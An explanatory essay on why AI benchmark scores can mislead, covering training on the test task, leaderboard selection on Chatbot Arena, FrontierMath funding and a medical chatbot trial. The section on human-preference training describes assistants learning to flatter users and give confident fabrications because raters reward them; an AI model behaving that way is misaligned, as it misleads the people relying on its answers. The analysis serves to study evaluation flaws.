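Some developers now account for possible leaks of test material when they announce results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws to run code of its choice. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that exposure to past software flaws might affect such results, so it also tested the model on two new benchmarks.

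The clearest case of a traceable consequence is a score that rises because a model has memorised answers, even if the questions leaked only after the benchmark's release.

### Practising the task without seeing the questions

A developer can train towards a test even if no test questions leak into its training data. Moritz Hardt and two colleagues call this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, rewriting documents to resemble test questions, and choosing the mix of documents based on benchmark scores. They do not regard it as malpractice. Users want models to answer questions, so it is hard to see why a developer should avoid training for that.

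In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much training on the test task affects comparisons between models. They took 56 models that had only been pretrained, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They evaluated these models on two of the most influential benchmarks of the period, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (a set of multi-step mathematics problems). They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such training around then.

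Newer models also tend to be bigger, so a direct comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers estimated the computation that went into each model and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

Here A is accuracy, C is computation, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computation. That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, which looks like very fast progress.

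Then they gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage disappeared because older models gained much more from the extra training than newer ones, and some rose from chance-level scores to far better ones.

To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap. They gave one copy of each older model the task training and left another copy unchanged. The trained copies outperformed the unchanged ones by about as much as the newer models had outperformed the older ones. Training both groups further removed the difference again.

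| Comparison | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training against those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further task training for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorisation. Models tested on ARC and HellaSwag usually aren't shown the answer options. Instead, the tester works out which option the model considers the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage when scored this way, but they were well ahead when the researchers listed the four options and had the models choose one, as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both versions, so memorising them could hardly explain the difference, which came from the newer models being better at multiple choice.

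The experiment cannot fully rule out that the 600,000 mathematics problems taught the models some mathematics. If they did, the newer models' original lead was real, and the extra training let the older models catch up. The experiment does show that the older models could catch up with very little computation compared with pretraining. Models trained with more computation still did better afterwards, and the relationship between computation and score was tighter than before.

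Whether the effect comes from a flaw depends on what people take the score to mean. If they read MMLU as a measure of general knowledge, the scores are flawed, because most of the apparent progress came from skill at multiple choice, which is irrelevant to general knowledge. If they only want to know which model will do better on questions in this format, the scores are sound, because the newer models were better at them. The dispute about Chicago children and fractions was similar. Developers who announce a new model usually want readers to take the score as a measure of general knowledge.

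### Rewarding right answers on similar problems

Since 2024, much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Benchmarks with checkable answers are scored the same way, so developers can easily build training problems that resemble them.

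Wang and Heckel (2026) asked in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* whether the resulting gains reflect better reasoning. They compared the model Qwen2.5-Math with versions that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. Those researchers reported that the larger versions beat the original by an average of 27 points.

Wang and Heckel needed to make all the models equally familiar with the task. Ordinary task training was unreliable for this, since one model's score on the benchmark MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the training set. They therefore trained each model on the test questions themselves, using the correct answer to only one. The model first practises on that question, which is enough to teach it the format. It then attempts the other questions repeatedly, and training rewards whichever answer it gives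 most often to each.

After this treatment, the average lead of 27 points nearly disappeared, and the original model beat several of the improved versions. But a group of models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead, so the method can detect a lead that does not come from familiarity.

To check whether practising on test questions without the answers amounts to cheating, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same. This training also made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more similar, as would be expected if unfamiliarity had been distorting them. That result is consistent with Desai and colleagues' finding that a shared answer format predicted rankings better than a shared subject did.

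Here too the treatment may teach some reasoning along with the format, which would hide part of a real improvement. The main results also concern one family of fairly small models. They give good reason to doubt a 27-point gain in a paper about a new training method, but much less reason to doubt today's leading models, which have had far more training of many kinds.

Unfamiliarity with a type of test can also make a model's score too low. Wang and Heckel asked models to diagnose clinical cases from the patient's history, examination and test results. Models that did poorly at first reached roughly the accuracy of doctors after training on this type of exercise. A hospital that compared the initial scores might have rejected a capable model.

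Reinforcement learning is now also used to train agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The 1,535 training tasks mentioned earlier are for agents that work through a computer's command line, and the benchmark Terminal-Bench also tests command-line work. A check for overlap can remove training tasks that duplicate test tasks, but it is not meant to remove the similarity between the two kinds of work, and that similarity is often why the training tasks were built.

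*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents get better with experience at business tasks, controls how similar its training tasks are to its test tasks. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks, all set in the same fictional business. An agent could improve by copying a template if the training tasks demonstrated the whole procedure that the test requires, but if they had nothing in common with the test, a failure to improve would not be evidence about the agent's ability to learn. The designers therefore spread the business's rules across the training tasks and combined them differently in the test tasks, so that an agent has to learn the rules and combine them itself. Few makers of ordinary benchmarks can do this, because they don't control what a model trained on.

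### When people are the judges

Some benchmarks use human judgments instead of an answer key. People see two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and a formula turns the wins and losses into a rating like a chess player's. Developers train on similar judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which replies people will choose, and training then pushes the assistant towards replies that the reward model rates highly.

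The assistant therefore learns to give the replies people like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and that the reward model inherits this bias. If the reward model favors length and confidence over accuracy, training pushes the assistant towards detailed fabrications. This pressure towards guessing is separate from the pressure created by right-or-wrong grading, and is another reason not to attribute the AA-Omniscience rates to benchmarks alone.

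Training can teach a model to flatter in the same way. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a business plan with a serious flaw, and one reply praises the plan while the other points out the flaw. If the rater also wrote the plan, they may well prefer the praise. Training on thousands of such choices will teach the assistant to agree with people as well as to help them. The size of this effect depends on how often raters choose praise when criticism would have served them better, which experiments would have to measure.

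Separate ratings for style and substance make the problem easier to see. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, gives agents office projects that would take weeks and rates their analysis separately from their presentation. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on analysis but worse on presentation. Its overall rating, which rose by about 90 points, would have hidden the decline. A single rating could just as easily hide worse analysis behind better presentation.

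Under Messick's rule, the harm from training a model on people's ratings counts against the ratings' validity only if it can be traced to a flaw in them. If a rating means only that people liked one model's replies more, then rewarding flattery is not a flaw, because people did like those replies more. The harm would come from training on the rating, and the rule would not count it. But people usually take such ratings to show which model gives better help, and then a pleasing style is construct-irrelevant variance. Writing new questions, which can fix the problem of leaked test questions, will not fix this, because a flattering model will flatter on the new ones too. Developers can also submit many versions of a model to a public leaderboard and keep the one that raters like best.

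### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, applies to most of these cases. A score is informative at first because models' scores differ mainly due to differences in ability. Once developers keep whatever changes raise the score, some of those changes will not improve the ability, especially if such changes are easier to make.

The two test flaws Messick described help predict how models will change. If a test leaves out part of the ability, developers can neglect that part without lowering the score. If the score also depends on something irrelevant, they can raise it by training for that. Real tests have both flaws to some degree, and a small flaw may do no harm for years, then a lot once developers start aiming for a higher score.

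Apple's study of web text comes closest to a controlled experiment on test-directed training. Researchers who choose pretraining documents already aim at benchmarks indirectly: they try a selection, train a model, look at its scores and adjust. Apple's researchers did so openly. They took practice questions from ten standard benchmarks and used software to find the documents most similar to them. They kept the test questions out. They then trained models on the top-ranked tenth of the collection. Across the whole project, they trained more than 500 models.

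Models trained this way averaged 66.5 on the ten targeted benchmarks, against 64.8 for a strong existing method of selecting documents. On 39 untargeted benchmarks, the same models averaged 44.2, against 46.3 for the existing method. If the untargeted benchmarks serve as the audit test, the calculation researchers used for Texas gives 1.7 − (−2.1) = 3.8 points of inflation. A reader who saw only the ten standard benchmarks would have concluded that the new models were better overall.

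The existing method's developers had also tuned it by testing candidates against benchmarks, and the 39 come from the same group's collection. Some of the method's lead on the 39 may therefore reflect that tuning rather than general ability. This makes the exact figure of 3.8 doubtful, but the gain on the ten clearly did not carry over to the 39.

Targeting one benchmark at a time had larger effects. Models trained on documents similar to HellaSwag, which tests common sense, got the best HellaSwag scores but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Models of the same size trained on documents similar to MMLU got 53% on that test.

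HellaSwag never covered general knowledge, so this loss of knowledge is not evidence against it as a test of common sense. The loss is like that of music lessons when a school drops them to prepare for a reading test. It does count against using the HellaSwag score, or the average of the ten, as a measure of general ability, because such a measure would leave out a large part of what it is supposed to cover.

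### Gains that carry over to other tests

Shared targets have also produced real progress. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Quanta Magazine gives the example of ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, which set off a revival of the field after a long period of low funding.

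CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, is an even better example. It has given many research groups the same goal since 1994. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how models by John Jumper and Demis Hassabis far outperformed all earlier methods in the contest, and how the two shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024 for their work on protein structure prediction. The winning method is useful even to biologists who have no interest in the contest.

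Open problems in mathematics are a test whose answers can't leak, because nobody knows them yet. In the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. A model that had only memorised answers or practised a format could not have done that. A very high benchmark score can therefore accompany a real ability to do new work, much as the mathematics gains under No Child Left Behind also appeared on NAEP. This doesn't show that aiming at benchmarks produced the ability, since developers were improving other things at the same time.

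The Apple study offers more direct evidence that aiming at benchmarks can itself help. Models trained on documents similar to the 39 other benchmarks averaged 65.0 on the ten standard ones, which the selection had not targeted. That was slightly above the existing method's 64.8 and clearly above the 63.3 of models trained on unselected documents. The result was much the same with the second collection of web text.

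The effect depended on the number of target benchmarks. The researchers added the 39 targets a few at a time, in two random orders. Scores on the ten standard benchmarks hardly changed between one target and five, then rose steadily as more were added. Some published methods for selecting training data target only one or two benchmarks.

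## How leaderboards select results and direct research

Benchmarks can have effects even if no developer changes how it trains a model. A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score will, on average, publish a score that is too high. A widely used benchmark can also influence which problems researchers work on.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and a leaderboard with unlimited data would rate each at 1,200. With limited data, each rating includes some random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, about two-thirds of ratings fall between 1,190 and 1,210, and a single submission is as likely to score too low as too high. But if the developer sees all ten ratings in private and publishes only the highest, the published rating will be about 1,215 on average.

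The extra 15 points come from the formula for the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution. If μ is the true rating and σ is the standard deviation of the luck,

expected best rating = μ + σ × e(N), where e(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that the other versions all have luck below x. We multiply by N because any of the versions could be the winner.

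| Versions tested | e(N) | Expected published rating (μ = 1,200, σ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

The gain grows slowly after the first few versions, but even a small gain can change which of two similar models ranks higher. If one developer submits ten versions and a rival with an equally good model submits one, each of the eleven ratings is equally likely to be the highest. The first developer then has a ten in eleven chance of finishing first. Its rating depends partly on how many versions it submitted, which is a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

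The effect is smaller when versions of a model make the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions. Ten copies that gave identical answers would get identical scores, so there would be nothing to choose between. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together.

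They also checked the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, 391 were too small to rule out luck, even if nobody had tested hidden versions. The typical gap was 0.17 times its standard error, and the usual test requires about 1.6. The top model's lead passed that test. It would still pass if the developer had secretly tried as many as 13 to 17 versions, or up to eight under stricter assumptions. On a crowded leaderboard, hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that pass the test before it is taken into account, because most other gaps are already too small to be reliable.

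### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on human preferences, visitors judge contests between two unnamed models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under false names and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta had 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

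Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They also tried the method themselves by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical models overlap. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11, so two equal models would differ by 12 points on average, and chance can easily explain a difference of 17. But Singh and colleagues were also worried about these chance differences, because a developer that can choose which result to publish will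 publish the higher score, 1,069.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures can't describe the same set of models, because more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' scores varied. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies a standard deviation of about 5 points from luck, which is plausible with that many votes.

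*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the leaderboard's side, adds that the simulation mixes real differences in quality between versions with luck. If one version is truly better, a benchmark should select it, and its high score is deserved. Only the part of the score due to luck is misleading, and that part shrinks as new people vote on the released model. This is a good answer to the concern about scores, but the correction may take a while. If the early votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 lucky votes followed by 2,000 fresh ones leave about half of the error.

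That answer is weaker against a complaint from the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote on his blog that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models. Without those scores, outsiders can't distinguish a developer with one good version and 26 poor ones from a developer with 27 good ones.

Developers on the leaderboard also benefit from receiving the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself. It also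 said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they build more.

Arena has changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy since April 2026, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the official list named only 47. Developers can still test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues considered a fixed limit on the number of versions and publication of withdrawn versions' scores among the most urgent changes, but the policy requires neither.

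### The two versions of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a launch post that Willison reproduced, the company's head of generative AI wrote that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1,417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. Meta released a different version for download, and it came 32nd when the Arena's organisers tested it (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

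Luck can't explain a fall of that size. The organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its replies were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. After a statistical adjustment for style, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Despite its title, the heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta denied training on test questions.

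Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports him saying that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

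If the team did use a different model for each benchmark, it was selecting the best result in a way that new votes cannot correct. Each score could be accurate for the model that earned it, but no single model would have all of them. A buyer who read the list as a description of one product would be wrong, even if none of the benchmarks were flawed. The ordinary version's 32nd place, itself a benchmark result, made the difference between the two versions clear.

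### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record score on it. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all of them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was keeping back. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it just before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI told readers of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

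There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on its held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Even without training on the problems, a developer with the answers can score as many versions of its model as it likes and announce the best result, which rivals without the answers cannot do.

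Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and access in future. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI also released an update addressing errors in 42% of the problems. The errors were unrelated to the funding, but outsiders could not have found most of them because only twelve of the 338 problems are public.

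### Whose questions researchers work on

When a benchmark becomes popular, its makers influence what other researchers try to improve. Branford and Kraft cite Koch and colleagues (2021) for the finding that a few elite institutions create the most influential benchmarks. They also cite Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) and Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) for the claim that the most popular benchmarks increasingly come from well-funded research and industry labs.

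These findings are about who makes popular benchmarks, and they don't show how much research would have gone elsewhere if other people had made them. The 445 papers in Bean and colleagues' review show that there are plenty of alternatives, so any concentration must be in which benchmarks people use.

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler analysed 20 sets of benchmark questions and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Most of the popular benchmarks for language models test only English. Branford and Kraft add that tests in less common languages are often translations from English, which have their own quality problems.

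Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is claimed to measure. A set of questions about American history may be a good test of American history. If a company presents the score as a measure of knowledge about the world, the test leaves out most of the world, which is construct underrepresentation. If a user in Kenya chooses a model by that score and gets wrong answers about Kenya, the harm can be traced to that flaw. If a researcher's work on Swahili gets little attention because others in the field are focused on an accurate English test, the loss doesn't come from a flaw in the test, so only the inclusive view would count it as part of validity.

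### Is benchmarking unjust?

Branford and Kraft think that both losses are injustices. They take the idea of structural injustice from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it for harm that many people produce together, often unintentionally, by following normal practices. They argue that leading a ranking brings citations, trust and customers, so researchers have good reason to work on the scores that count. Competing for those scores takes a great deal of money and computing power, so well-funded labs can set the terms of the competition and receive most of the rewards.

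Young described five "faces of oppression". Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking and leave out the fifth, violence, which they see as only indirectly linked to it.

| Face of oppression | Their claim about benchmarking | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many people do the work of improving shared scores, and rich companies turn the gains into products | Mostly interpretation, though Singh and colleagues measured who receives the Arena's data |
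| Marginalisation | Researchers who lack computing power, or who study less common languages, get little recognition | Data on the coverage of question sets, but no measure of lost recognition |
| Powerlessness | Researchers and the public have to accept scores on terms they cannot change | Interpretation of how the field and its regulators use scores |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's idea of a right answer passes for a neutral standard | Data on the coverage of question sets, and interpretation of its effect |

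Branford and Kraft then use a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. A structural injustice is pure if nobody intends it or could easily stop it, avoidable if powerful people could change it but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. Branford and Kraft consider the injustice in benchmarking avoidable. They accept that most researchers mean well, but argue that the harms are now foreseeable and that large companies have the means to reduce them.

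The weakest step in the argument is Branford and Kraft's causal claim that developers collect less text from Eastern and Southern regions because it costs money and does not raise scores on Western tests. The claim is plausible, given that the models in Apple's study did worse on benchmarks that their training data did not target. But that study did not compare regions, and developers have other reasons to favor English, such as the amount of English text online and demand from paying customers. Researchers could test the claim better with the method that economists used to study No Child Left Behind. They could check whether models improve faster in a language after it gets a widely reported benchmark than in similar languages without one.

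The moral step is also stronger for some people than for others. Workers who write and label test data often have low, unstable pay and close supervision, much like the people Young had in mind. Researchers are skilled and have professional standing, and Branford and Kraft admit that Young's definition would seem to exclude them from the powerless. They answer that others may not recognise a researcher's work as progress if it ignores the accepted benchmarks. A research lead interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said much the same about getting published. This is a real constraint, but more data would not settle whether it amounts to oppression.

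Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public into thinking that AI is becoming more human-like and make the subject seem beyond outsiders' understanding. By the time their paper appeared, AI had disproved two well-known conjectures, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, so high mathematics scores did reflect a real ability.

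### What common tasks protect against

Those two results also show why many researchers want to keep common tasks. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce the problems their AI solves but not the ones it fails to solve. This again selects the best results, but here nobody outside knows whether a company that solved five famous problems tried six or six thousand.

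Their remedy is a benchmark of 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Without a fixed list, readers would probably have heard only about the two successes. A fixed list also lets people compare a little-known lab with a famous one on equal terms, if the little-known lab can afford the attempts.

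Branford and Kraft want more people to help decide what the tests cover, and they want testing to be local and specific to a use. They would keep shared standards, which they say science will always need. Their proposal is compatible with a fixed list of tasks and full reporting of results, but it would change who writes the list. For the Erdős problems, one mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose the 68 from 652 candidates based on his judgment of their interest and difficulty.

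## Benchmark scores in decisions to deploy, buy and regulate AI

The 2014 *Standards* use a kindergarten readiness test to show that a good prediction does not always justify a decision. A school district tests children before they start and turns away those with low scores. If high scorers do better at the main kindergarten tasks, the test is a valid predictor of readiness. But this doesn't show that turning low scorers away is best for them, because they might gain more from kindergarten than from another year at home.

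Suppose that high scorers would end the year with 80 points out of 100 on kindergarten tasks, while low scorers would end it with 50 if admitted and 35 if kept at home. If the two groups are the same size, turning the low scorers away raises the class average from 65 to 80. The policy looks successful if the district checks only the admitted pupils, but it leaves each excluded child 15 points worse off without raising anyone else's score. To discover this, the district would have to compare low scorers who were admitted with similar children who weren't. Studies of the Gesell test made this kind of comparison and found no academic benefit from waiting.

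The district is relying on a theory of action, the stated chain of steps by which using a test is supposed to produce a benefit. Decisions to deploy AI rely on one too, and it usually contains three claims:

1. The system scores well on a benchmark.
2. It will perform well in the setting where people will use it.
3. Using it will leave people better off than they would otherwise be.

A hospital can support the first claim with a score on medical exam questions. The second claim requires results from the hospital's own patients, and the third requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the system.

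### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested all three claims in one randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten short cases, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each case until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each case might indicate.

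The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them up to two cases each. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, some used Llama 3 and some used Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

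When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, by a factor of 1.76. If a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did.

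The models did well alone but poorly when people used them, and those people did no better than people without them. One reason is that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described much the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

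People also had trouble recognising the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Ordinary tests barely predicted how well people did with the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to people's success rates, and in several instances a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

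The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or more confusedly. The scoring may also exaggerate how much better the models did alone than the participants did. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they worked alone, that explains some of their lead.

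The models also date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. But better medical knowledge could not have closed much of this gap, because the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case. A model that asked better questions and gave clearer advice might close much of it, but only a new trial with real people could show whether current models do.

The problem also affects doctors. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than doctors using it.

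### Where the 61 points went

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) attributes the gap between model and user to unstated assumptions in the evaluation. Testing the models alone assumed that a doctor would describe the case, that the model would answer without conversation, and that its answer would be final. Raman and colleagues used data from the trial to drop these assumptions one at a time.

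| What happens | Accuracy in naming a condition | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a case written by doctors | 95% | |
| The model reads a patient's own description | 83% | 12 |
| The model and the patient have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The patient names the condition afterwards | 34% | 30 |

The losses add up to 61 points. The first two come from assumptions that Raman and colleagues call "task assumptions" because researchers can test them with conversations alone. The last 30 points come from an "outcome assumption", which researchers can test only by finding out what people do after the conversation. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half of the gap and that closing the rest requires studies of real behaviour.

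The split is approximate. If Raman and colleagues had introduced conversation before patients' own descriptions, the 31 points might not have divided into 12 and 19. By the trial's own count, averaged over the three models, about 69% of conversations included a relevant condition, not 64%. Using that figure would move five points from the first half of the gap to the second. The last 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything the earlier steps missed.

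*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), an August article by the same researchers for a wider audience, attributes the 30 points to whether patients follow what the model tells them. If a model correctly diagnoses appendicitis and the patient ignores it, the result is the same as a wrong answer. Ignored advice must account for some of the loss, but the models usually offered several possibilities, most of them wrong, so even a patient who trusted the model completely had to choose among them. A benchmark could penalise a model for listing the right answer among wrong ones without involving patients. Better benchmarks might therefore close more than half of the gap.

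The article also reports that access to a model had no significant effect on patients' understanding, but in the trial, people with a model were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition.

Some of the drop in performance can occur before any patient is involved. Raman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in which models that do well on medical licensing exams did up to 15% worse at diagnosing cases from real hospital data. Unlike exam questions, which supply all the information needed, real cases often require doctors to work with information that is incomplete or still changing.

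None of this counts against MedQA as a test of medical knowledge, and a company can still use the score to claim that its model can pass a licensing exam. But if the company offers the score as evidence that the model will help patients, the test suffers from construct underrepresentation, because it doesn't measure how well the model gets people to describe their symptoms or explains its answers to them. If a clinic adopts the model on that evidence and a patient stays at home with a dangerous headache, the harm can be traced to this gap in the test.

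A system can also fail to help even when its users like it. In a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2026), which Raman and colleagues also describe, health workers used a language model while deciding which patients to test for diseases such as malaria. The model led them to rethink their decisions, and they rated the notes they wrote with its help more favourably, but they became no better at testing the patients who needed it. Like votes on Chatbot Arena, their approval was a poor measure of whether the model's advice was good enough to improve care.

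### Choosing which model to buy

The trial also shows what might have happened to a clinic that chose among the three models by their scores alone.

| | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions named per answer by people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
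| No model | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Llama 3 did best alone and Command R+ did worst. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users seem to have named the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error for the three models overlap in the last two columns, so their order there may be due to chance. Even so, nothing suggests that the order in the first column would have helped the clinic choose a model.

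The bottom row matters more to a buyer. For naming conditions, the best choice was to buy none of the three. A leaderboard cannot show this because it compares models with one another, and showing that people will be better off with a model requires comparing it with having no model.

In the 1970s, the US government used sample tasks as benchmarks to choose which computers to buy, as Raji and colleagues describe. Relying on benchmarks seems more reasonable in this case than in choosing an AI medical assistant, because it requires fewer assumptions. If the sample tasks resemble an office's real work, the computer that finishes them sooner will probably finish the real work sooner too, whoever uses it. With a medical assistant, the result depends on what the user types and how they interpret the reply.

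Interviews by Hardy and colleagues suggest that companies may use benchmark scores more to rule products out than to choose one. Using scores to drop weak candidates before testing the rest is easier to defend than using them to make the final choice. It can still exclude a capable model, because such a model may score badly only for lack of practice with the test's format, as on Wang and Heckel's clinical cases.

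### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or border control and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the Act that includes the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026.

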